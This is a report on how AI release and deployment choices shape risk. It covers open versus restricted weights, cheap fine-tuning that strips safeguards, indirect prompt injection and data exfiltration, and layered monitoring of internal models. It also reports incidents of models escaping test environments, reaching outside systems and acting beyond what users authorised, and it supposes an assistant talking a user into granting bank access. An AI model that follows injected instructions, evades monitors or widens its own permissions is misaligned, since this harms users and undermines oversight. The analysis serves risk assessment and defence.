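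A provider can update its service to repair a safeguard after someone has found a way round it. Before Fable 5 returned at the start of July, Anthropic added a classifier against the technique that had prompted the government's action. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Users of the service did not have to install anything and could not keep the old version.

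The repair inconvenienced honest users. Anthropic said it deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company acknowledges that, even so, classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and users can trick them with unusual prompts (jailbreaking).

Withdrawing access to a model limits how long a harm can continue. A provider can cut off one customer or everyone at once, as in June, when Anthropic posted a notice apologising for the disruption and saying that it was working to restore access. Withdrawal cannot undo what has already happened, so a user who has obtained a working exploit still has it after losing the account.

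These safeguards also make a public service harder for outsiders to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. It did this with every question on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Some testers also withheld their private questions because of Anthropic's data-retention policy. The organisations' results may reflect what an ordinary customer gets, but they are little guide to what an attacker would get if the filter failed. Testing for that requires access to the model without the filter.

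### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its latest model about two weeks before opening it to the public. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon", with cyber defence among its main uses. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, describes this as when the model reached everyday users.

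Argon is now a public hosted service, mostly for paying users. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), developers and companies pay by the token, and individuals use the model through Google's AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions. Output cost $10 per million tokens until the end of November and $20 after that.

Google still reserves some abilities for vetted customers. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other defenders early access to advanced models, and some partners can use a separate model called Gemini for cyber. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. A partner may give access only to its own security teams, must track how they use it, and may not resell or share it. When Argon became public, Google was expanding the programme to hundreds more partners.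 The restriction has moved from the general model to a specialised one, and an assessor who looks only at Argon's public status would miss it.

### Why nobody can take back open weights

A set of weights is an ordinary computer file. Once a developer publishes it, people can copy it to their own machines, pass it on and run it without an internet connection. Deleting the original download page doesn't remove those copies, and if the developer publishes a safer version, an attacker has no reason to install it.

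Toh and Jain point out that a developer has no means of controlling a copy of its model once someone has downloaded it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer may never learn of a breach. The Centre for Future Generations cites Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

The developer of an open-weight model must therefore do its safety work before release. It can test the model, train it to refuse harmful requests, and decide how large a model to release and when. A mistake at this stage is permanent, whereas the host of a model can correct mistakes later.

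The same features also bring benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a foreign company. Researchers can repeat one another's experiments and inspect the model for faults, and speakers of a language the developer neglected can adapt the model to it. Users also do not depend on one supplier, which might raise its prices or have to switch a model off, as Anthropic did in June.

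The category of open-weight models is also very broad. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations compared the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and found that some were about 400 times as large as others. The largest may warrant a level of caution that would be hard to justify for the smallest.

### Evaluations of altered copies

A developer tests one version of a model. After release, others can fine-tune it, merge it with another model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or build it into an agent with tools. They can then publish the result for someone else to alter again. Toh and Jain argue that people can turn a model that passed its safety tests into modified versions that would have failed them, and nobody has to test those versions before use.

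Several experiments have shown that further training can weaken or remove a model's safeguards. Simon Lermen and colleagues took the largest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained a small set of additional parameters to undo its safety training. The computing cost less than $200. Another group needed only about a hundred examples to override a model's safeguards. A third found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken them, so a well-meaning user may do this by accident. These experiments used models several generations old, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of altering a large model today. But they show that removing a safeguard can cost a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model.

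Removing refusals does not necessarily give a model new abilities. If the original could not design a working exploit, a copy that never refuses may still fail to produce one. A capability test can therefore still be informative about that copy if the testers had already bypassed the refusals, but a test of how often the original refuses cannot. Neither test is a reliable guide once someone has trained the model on specialised data or given it tools that the testers did not have.

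A developer can reduce this uncertainty by attacking its own model before release. Commey notes that OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its gpt-oss open-weight models and evaluated the results before releasing the models in 2025. Such a test shows what a determined attacker could do with the methods and budget the developer chose, but better methods may appear later, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

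Users can sometimes remove a hosted model's protections too. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its provider sold. Such a provider can at least detect the customer, close the account and change the service.

### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open release often reply that an assessor should count only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Commey credits Sayash Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that assessors must measure an open model's risk against its substitutes.

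The argument rests on the moral premise that harm which would have happened anyway is no reason to withhold a model. For example, if a fraudster can already write convincing letters with last year's free model, this year's release does not make the fraud possible.

The argument then needs the factual premise that people who intend harm have substitutes, such as other models, search engines, textbooks or experts for hire. The substitutes must also be adequate, meaning they can do the same task about as well with about the same money, skill and time. This is the most demanding premise, because models can match each other at one task and differ at another. Commey points out that a model may replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion autonomously.

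If all these premises hold, publishing the model adds little risk, and withholding it gives up the benefits for almost no gain in safety. This conclusion applies only to the tasks and people for which the premises are true, so an argument about fraudulent letters can't be used to show that the model adds little risk of biological weapons.

Anthropic applied this reasoning to the report that led to the restrictions of June 2026. Anthropic (2026) found that other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but giving substitute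 models the same task and comparing the results is a sound method.

The baseline changes, however, because each model that people can freely obtain becomes part of what they could already do when an assessor considers the next one. If a regulator approved every release that added no more than 5 per cent to the expected harm from misuse, measured against the models then available, twenty releases that each added 5 per cent would all be approved. Together they would multiply the expected harm by about 2.65.

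The order of releases also matters more than it should. If three companies have equally capable models, the first release accounts for all the marginal risk, and the other two companies can truthfully say that theirs add none. If all three publish on the same day, each can say that its own release made no difference.

An assessor can compare a new model both with those available today, to see whether withholding it would achieve anything, and with those available at a fixed date in the past, to see how far total risk has risen. If the first comparison shows little added risk and the second shows a lot, restricting a single model will not help much, and governments would do better to strengthen defences or agree on rules that bind every developer. The assessor should compare benefits in the same way, because defenders gain little from a new model if a nearly identical one is already free to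 download.

### A welfare model of withholding

People and organisations have different substitutes for a model, which a single baseline does not capture. An intelligence agency may be able to steal the model's weights or build a rival, while a volunteer who maintains free software can do neither. Commey uses a mathematical model of this difference to study which release policy would benefit society most.

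The model compares four policies for a laboratory that already has an AI model with both harmful and beneficial uses. The laboratory can keep the AI model under controlled access, or give it to selected defenders for a time and then publish the weights. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Three groups respond to the choice: sophisticated adversaries, who can pursue substitutes; opportunistic adversaries, who act only if access is easy; and defenders spread across many organisations.

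When access is restricted, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders each obtain an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes that their chance of obtaining one in any month does not depend on how long they have already waited. A rate of λ per year then gives an average wait of 1/λ years. The illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

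To compare the groups, the model gives less weight to later years, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35. The discounted time that a group can expect to have the capability is

discounted time = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ)).

This comes to 2.09 years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. Restriction gives an advantage in access to whichever group has the higher rate.

Another result concerns how much capability an immediate release adds by a given date. If the model is worth q to a group, release adds on average

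added capability = q × e^(−λt)

after t years, because e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute. With equal usefulness and the rates above, release adds 0.39q for the adversaries after one year and 0.50q for the defenders. Opportunists have almost no chance of finding a substitute on their own, so for them it adds nearly the whole of q. That is the best argument for restriction in the model, and it has little to do with spies or hostile states.

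Access is only one part of welfare, which the model calculates as

welfare = discounted total of (benefits − harm) − one-time irreversible losses.

The benefits of releasing a model's weights include privacy, competition and local control. The harm includes opportunistic misuse, and it grows disproportionately as the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do widens. Defenders narrow that gap by using the model themselves and by reaching more software, since volunteers in different countries protect software that one central team would never examine. Some losses also persist because nobody can recall the weights.

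The faster sophisticated adversaries can switch to substitutes, the stronger the case for open release over control, because control then achieves less. In a simplified version of the theoretical model, there can be a rate of substitution below which control is better and above which open release is better. There may also be no such threshold, because control is better at any rate if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, and open release is better at any rate if the benefits of openness are large enough.

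With the illustrative figures, giving defenders the model 1.72 years before publishing it scores best, at −1.067. Open weights with safeguards score −1.112, controlled access −1.459, and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The first two scores are too close, and the figures too speculative, to justify choosing between these two options. The 1.72-year period is also near the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

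Commey then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6 per cent of them, the period for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These percentages are shares of the chosen combinations, not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came first 7.7 per cent of the time when the input ranges were narrow and 32.3 per cent when they were wide.

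Opportunistic misuse had a particularly large effect. Controlled access was the best option in only 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range, but in 38.2 per cent in the highest. The speed of adversary substitution had a smaller effect, with controlled access falling from 25.3 per cent of combinations in the slowest quarter to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. An assessor applying the model should therefore put at least as much effort into estimating opportunistic misuse as into estimating how soon a rival state will catch up.

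Several assumptions limit what can be concluded from the model. It assumes that each group has either an adequate substitute or none, though real substitutes are often partial. It also assumes that the groups obtain substitutes independently, which leaves out a public leak that would reach both groups at once. The analyst has to supply a number for the cost of catastrophe. The model is most useful for showing which facts a dispute about release depends on, most of which nobody has measured yet.

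### Whether restriction delays defenders

The objection that restriction hurts defenders more than attackers is strongest when defenders have no way to get the restricted model. In Commey's controlled-access case, defenders must wait for a substitute, just as adversaries do. A vetting programme gives them another route, and the paper allows the rates of independent routes to be added. If vetting would reach a typical defender after six months on average, a rate of 2 per year, the defenders' total rate rises from 0.70 to 2.70. Their discounted time with the capability rises from 1.90 to 2.53 years, well above the adversaries' 2.09.

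Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Free accounts are not eligible. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show, among other things, a year of business registration and two certified testers. The people who find such conditions hardest to meet often have no other way to use a comparable model.

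Anthropic has tried to reach some of them in other ways. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help volunteers secure open-source software. In October 2026 the company added free, regular security scans for open-source projects.

Access does not protect anything until defenders have used it to repair their systems. For a period of exclusive access lasting τ years, Commey gives the probability that a typical defender finishes before the adversary finds a substitute and before public release:

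probability = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and λ is the adversaries' rate. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from allowing only a handful of organisations to use a model of this class to releasing a public version in less than three months. With the illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95, three months would give a defender a 42 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a period without end would give 72 per cent. If defenders deployed at a rate of only 0.5 and adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 4, even an endless period would give just 11 per cent. The comparison is a loose one, because the formula assumes that public release means open weights, and Anthropic released a hosted model with filters.

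Early access has so far done less than its supporters hoped. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that partners in Project Glasswing, its first programme of restricted access to Mythos, had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. This suggests that a head start is not sufficient protection by itself. Open release would not necessarily have worked better, because more people would then have been finding the same unrepaired flaws, some with the aim of exploiting them.

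### Whether restriction concentrates power

A provider that decides who may use its strongest model has power over researchers, customers and competitors. Under its programme's terms, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Security firms need separate approval to use the programme's models in their services or products, and they cannot yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model. Anthropic sells its own code-scanning product, so it has a commercial interest in some of these decisions. Identity checks add to the imbalance because, as Techzine noted, a company may end up holding scans of its users' identity documents and data about the shape of their faces.

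Competition weakens this objection somewhat, because a customer whom Anthropic rejects can apply to Google. A more direct reply is to let somebody other than the developer write the rules. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access that national AI safety institutes or an international standards body would administer. Models for learning would have limited capabilities, and anyone could download them anonymously. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, all use would be recorded, and the weights would not be public.

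A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it and what its developer can show about its purpose and safety. The model would fall into the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a developer could not avoid strict controls by calling a powerful model educational. The Centre for Future Generations also wants openness to depend on demonstrated safety. In 2025 it found no common standard for deciding how open a model should be, so one company could publish the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release.

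Public tiers would make decisions easier to challenge, but they would give a regulator much of the power they took from companies. They would also need frequent revision, because a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. If other countries allow people to download an equivalent model, the top tier will restrict only those who obey the rules. Fable and Mythos use the same weights to serve both the public and vetted specialists, so a regulator would have to assign tiers to whole systems, including their filters, and separately forbid publication of the weights.

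### Leaks and rival models

Restricting access to a model loses much of its value when someone steals the weights or publishes an equally capable model. How much it loses depends on who gets the capability. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so ordinary criminals do not benefit from the theft as they would from an equivalent model that anyone can download for free.

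Commey works through the case of a state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model no longer changes what that state can do, so only the effects on other people matter. Open weights with safeguards are then better if

yearly benefits + harm that defenders prevent − added opportunistic misuse > ρ × added irreversible loss.

With the paper's illustrative figures, the yearly benefits of openness are 0.26, the added misuse is about 0.21 and the right-hand side is 0.13. Open release would be better if defenders used the model to prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year, a little over a third of the misuse that would get past the default safeguards. Those figures favour openness, but if the misuse doubled, defenders would have to prevent more than about 0.29 units a year for open release to remain better.

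Restricting a model may also be worthwhile when everyone expects a rival to catch up. If a comparable open model is a year away, restriction spares society a year of casual misuse and gives defenders a year to prepare. By the time the rival appears, the provider may have a stronger model to restrict. The provider can also widen access later if defences improve or rivals appear, as Anthropic did between Mythos and Fable, but it cannot restrict access to weights it has already published. This is a reason to start with restricted access when the evidence is poor. It is a weaker reason where delay itself does permanent damage, for example if attackers break into a power grid that its operators could have secured with the model.

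## What a system is connected to and allowed to do

Two companies with the same access to the same hosted model can run very different risks. One might use it only for chat, while the other connects it to the company's email, shared files and bank account. Neither has changed the model, and both would pass the provider's identity checks.

### How a tool turns text into an action

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a description of the available tools and how to call them. The model's output may then include a request to send an email, with an address, a subject and a message. Software around the model detects the request, checks whether the system has permission and, if so, sends the email from an account whose password the model may never receive. The software adds the result to the model's input, the model produces its next output, and the cycle continues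 until the model gives a final answer.

If a chatbot drafts an email with the wrong address, the user can correct it, but if the model has an email tool, the software sends the message to the wrong person. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The last chance to stop a bad request comes after the model produces it and before the software executes it, so the software's checks at that point are very important.

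A system that reads emails or web pages takes in text that strangers wrote, some of it false or hostile. If the system also has access to private data, it can reveal that data even if the model has memorised none of it. For example, a developer may remove every secret from the training data but connect a search tool that retrieves documents the user should not see. A system that can act on other systems can delete records, send messages or spend money.

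Errors also spread through connected systems. Suppose an assistant misreads 40 boxes on a delivery note as 400 and enters that figure in a company's stock list. The ordering software cancels the next delivery because the shelves appear to be full, and the website keeps selling boxes the company doesn't have. Both programs handle the number correctly, and nobody questions it because it comes from the company's own records. Stix and colleagues want deployers to look for such cascades before deployment, among ordinary programs as well as AI systems. Deployers would work out how a failure would spread and have testers try to cause one.

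### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an attack that makes a model, or the software around it, treat text the attacker controls as instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page, a PDF or an email. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's emails might read one that tells it to forward the latest contracts to an outside address, and the user may never open that email.

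The attack can work because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give priority to the rules, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. Attackers can also evade filters that search for suspicious words by changing the language, formatting or characters. If the assistant saves notes for later, the attacker's instructions may end up in its memory and affect unrelated tasks.

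Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. A jailbreaker is often the user, but in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. Identity checks and account closures are little help against indirect injection because the account belongs to an honest customer and the attacker does not need one.

To steal data in this way, an attacker needs a system that can reach private data, a way to get text into the system, and a way to get the data out. A deployer can prevent the theft by removing any one of these. The way out is the easiest to overlook. A system that can only read web pages can still leak data, because it can include the data in the web address it requests, which the page's owner receives.

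### What tests have measured

Adding a tool does not always make a model much better at a task. In April 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. GPT-4o answered 0.6 per cent correctly without a browser and 1.9 per cent with one. The reasoning model o1, also without a browser, answered 9.9 per cent. Deep Research, a system OpenAI had trained to search the web at length, answered 51.5 per cent. Its lead over GPT-4o with a browser would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult questions and had trained Deep Research on similar ones.

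All of these models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the results suggest that a tool's effect depends on how well the model can use it. A deployer who approved a browser for last year's model should therefore review that decision when a better model replaces it, even if the tools stay the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also links capability to tools, rating the Astra model as critical for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. New connections can also make an old assessment obsolete. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its reports on a model if new integrations increase the risk.

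Anthropic published the results of prompt injection tests in August 2025, when it began a trial of a version of Claude that works inside a web browser. Its testers tried 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without special protections, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. New protections reduced the success rate to 11.2 per cent.

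Those figures are success rates for attacks that testers designed, so they do not mean that one email in nine would mislead the system. But attackers can try more than once. If each of ten attempts had an independent 11.2 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a system that recognises one trick may recognise a variation of it. Current systems may also resist attacks much better. Even so, a system that failed once in 200 attacks would fail about five times a year if it received 1,000 hostile messages a year. How much harm those failures did would depend on what the system has permission to do.

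### An office assistant gains access in stages

For example, a building firm might have forty employees and €600,000 in its current account. Its office manager uses an AI assistant in a chat window that isn't connected to any other system, so the worst the assistant can do is give her bad advice. The firm then extends the assistant's access three times.

First, the firm lets the assistant read the shared mailbox and files and show its answers to the manager. The worst credible outcome is a fraud in which she makes the payment herself. Hidden instructions in an email that appears to come from the concrete supplier cause the assistant to tell her that the supplier has changed its bank account, and she pays €90,000 to a thief.

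Next, the firm lets the assistant send emails and edit files. An injected instruction can now cause harm without deceiving the manager. The assistant could send the payroll and client list to a stranger, overwrite the project files, and email every client in the firm's name. If the clients have assistants too, the email could pass the same instruction to those assistants. The firm might lose its clients and spend weeks rebuilding its records.

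Finally, the manager gives the assistant her bank login so that it can pay invoices. One email could now cause it to transfer the entire €600,000 in a few minutes. If the bank cannot recover the money, the firm may be unable to pay wages, and forty people may lose their jobs.

A deployer can apply Stix and colleagues' steps to each extension by asking whether the task needs it, considering every action it could enable, and then restricting its permissions to the minimum the task requires. The last step is the principle of least privilege, a long-established rule in computer security.

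| New access | Does the job need it? | What else could it enable? | Least permission that does the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes, for invoices and current projects | Employees could see colleagues' salaries or medical certificates | Read the invoice mailbox and current project folders, with no personnel files and no web access |
| Write | Partly: the manager wants less typing, and drafts provide that | The assistant could accept contract terms or delete evidence of its mistakes | Save drafts for the manager to send, and add new versions of files without deleting old ones |
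| Pay | Only for routine invoices from known suppliers | The assistant could pay invoices twice, or pay for goods that never arrived | Pay up to €2,000 at a time and €10,000 a day, only to accounts that a person has approved |

With these payment limits, an attacker who takes over the assistant cannot send money to a new account. If the assistant starts making mistakes on Friday and nobody checks until Monday morning, it can misdirect at most €30,000, all of it to suppliers who can return it. The limits reduce the largest possible loss by 95 per cent, although the model may be as easy to mislead as before.

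The bank or the payment software has to enforce the limits. An instruction telling the assistant not to make large payments is much weaker, because an injection can contradict it and the assistant may lose track of it during a long task, which is one of the conditions in *The Missing Boundary*'s experiments. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise separate deterministic controls, which always apply the same rule, from efforts to make the model more robust.

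Human approval is another control, but people have limited attention. If the manager had to approve 200 actions a day, spending ten seconds on each would take her 33 minutes, and she would probably soon stop reading the requests. If the assistant asked only about new payees and large invoices, she might have four requests a day and could phone the supplier about each one. Stix and colleagues therefore treat the choice of permissions as a trade-off between the benefits of wider permissions and the risk of less oversight.

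Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant, because people want one partly so that they don't have to specify every task in advance. A deployer can grant permissions for one task and let them expire, but each new request for permission interrupts the user, who may eventually grant everything. The system might also persuade the user to widen its access. At the building firm, for example, the assistant might tell the manager that it could finish sooner with her bank login.

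Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to keep widening what AI systems can reach. They use the term "state of vulnerability" for the point at which advanced systems have, or could acquire, enough resources and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be an ordinary malfunction rather than a system with goals of its own. They think such malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. They base their forecast on a theoretical model, but its practical implication, that deployers should remove old permissions as well as think carefully about new ones, is modest and easier to accept.

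### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of the company's own AI tools on the way. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the sequence from Binance's report:

- In June, an employee who worked on the exchange's wallets, which store cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who was on the wallet team.
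- In September, another engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a company that did not exist.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' computers.
- On 29 October, they used one of those computers, with credentials stolen from the other, to start the theft. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes and made their last transfer nearly four hours after the first.

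Binance managed to freeze about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, mainly blames "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write software. By this account, the first employee tried to install an AI coding tool in June and got the tampered program instead. This link to AI is weak, since the attackers could have used an advertisement for any software that engineers like. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also blamed AI, saying that it is "making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, wrote before Binance published its report and expected AI to accelerate such attacks soon.

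Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, disagrees. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the only new element was the victim's AI tool. The attackers also used a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy code, none of which, he said, required a model.

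Segal's account fits the sequence of events better. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer before they used the AI tool, and they still needed stolen credentials afterwards. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, also pointed to a compromised laptop. The tool may still have been important, but Reuters does not describe what it could access or what the attackers did with it. Removing it might only have delayed the attackers if they had another way into the wallet developers' computers. If it was their only way in, narrower permissions could have prevented the largest cryptocurrency theft in history.

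The case also shows a weakness in controls on who may use a system. A person familiar with the hack told Reuters that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets. That restriction protected the money only as long as nobody could get into those engineers' computers from a colleague's. An attacker on an employee's computer can look like the employee, so an AI tool that accepts staff requests may carry out the attacker's requests without any prompt injection. The deployer has to assume that someone may steal a legitimate user's account, and limit what any single account can do through the tool.

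### Models that the developer has not released

A model can pose a risk to the public before its developer releases it. Employees may give it permissions that no customer could, and much of the internal use of models is in AI research, which Stix and colleagues class as a high-stakes context. Limiting a model to employees does reduce some risks, because a thousand employees include fewer fraudsters than a hundred million customers, and the company knows who its employees are and can withdraw the model from all of them at once.

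OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides how it handles a model into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and keeps them in isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use the model in their ordinary work before the public can use it.

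At that stage the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems it uses to develop and run its products. A mistake by the building firm's assistant harms one firm and perhaps its customers, but a fault that an internal model introduces into a developer's source code could affect everyone who uses the developer's products, even though none of them has access to the model.

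The number of users is also a poor guide to the number of actions. If 1,000 employees each ran agents that took 500 actions a day, the agents would take 500,000 actions daily. If a monitor flagged one in 10,000, the security staff would have 50 alerts a day to review. OpenAI has run large teams of agents in research, including 10,000 that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the mathematics of fluid motion.

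Since isolation no longer protects the company's systems once employees use a model, OpenAI relies more on other safeguards:

- It tests how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of employees' work with Codex, its coding assistant.
- It tests whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. A model that writes down its intention to cheat as it reasons is easier to monitor than one that does not.
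- It installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in the public version.
- It generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on a reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to them.
- It monitors everything that its frontier models produce, and looks especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

OpenAI reasons that if one layer fails, another can prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alarm. How well this works depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose a model's training fails to prevent 10 per cent of harmful actions in some situation, and a monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions overall. If the failures are unrelated, 1 per cent of harmful actions get through. If the monitor is also a language model and the same text causes both to fail, the monitor might miss half of the actions that the training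 failed to prevent, and 5 per cent would get through. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's list of layers which case is closer to the truth.

On 20 September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

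OpenAI says that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, but that doesn't include the time people take to decide to give the instruction. An agent that acted every five seconds would take seven more actions in 35 seconds and 1,800 in two and a half hours, so slow human decisions are a much bigger problem than a slow shutdown. OpenAI has partly addressed the delay in deciding by pausing work automatically if a monitor finds that a model has reached the internet. That rule suits research, where no model should be online, but not internal deployment, where models have internet access and a monitor has to assess how they use it.

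In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. The incident shows that unreleased models can harm outsiders, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites it as evidence of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

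Internal use can also make a later release safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited group of employees used. It failed in ways the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring it on a limited basis, the company built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions rather than single steps, and gave users more control. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the model's persistence, which had helped it disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry, also gave it more opportunities to do things users had not authorised.

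It is better for a small, monitored group to discover such failures than for the public to. This supports internal trials with narrow permissions, but a company that gives a new model access to the company's source code and infrastructure on the first day gets less protection from having few users. Because risk can come before release, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its highest, "Critical" level of capability, "irrespective of deployment plans".

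People outside the company have few ways to check any of this. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication, but when there is disagreement, an internal group decides. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Amos Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. California already has some rules on internal use. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

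The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). For a risk assessment, the most useful disclosure would be a list of the systems that an internal model can change and the actions it can take without approval, which would be much more informative than the number of employees who use the model.

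## How many people use it: reach as a source of risk

A model's reach, the number of people who use it, may grow from a group of employees the developer can list to hundreds of millions of people after a public release. This growth changes the risk even if the model, its tools and its permissions stay the same.

### Three effects of scale

More users means more people who might misuse the model. Suppose one person in ten million wants to commit a particular serious crime and could do so only with the model's help. The chance of finding at least one such person among 10,000 users is about 0.1 per cent. Among 100 million users there would be ten on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000. These estimates assume that users are a random sample of the population, which is optimistic because a model that helps criminals will attract them.

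Small effects on individual users can also add up. Suppose a chatbot slightly favours one side of a political question and shifts the view of 1 user in 1,000. It changes 10 minds among 10,000 users and 100,000 among 100 million. This assumes that the rate is the same in both groups, that every shift goes in the same direction and lasts, and that users do not influence anyone else. If the chatbot pushed another 1 user in 1,000 the other way, the net effect would be zero. If users repeated its arguments to their friends, the effect would be larger.

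Ten changed votes almost never decide a national election, but if 100,000 voters in one country switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 200,000, which can decide a close one. Researchers would also struggle to detect the shift. A survey comparing users with non-users would need about 3.9 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a rise in support from 50 to 50.1 per cent at the usual significance level.

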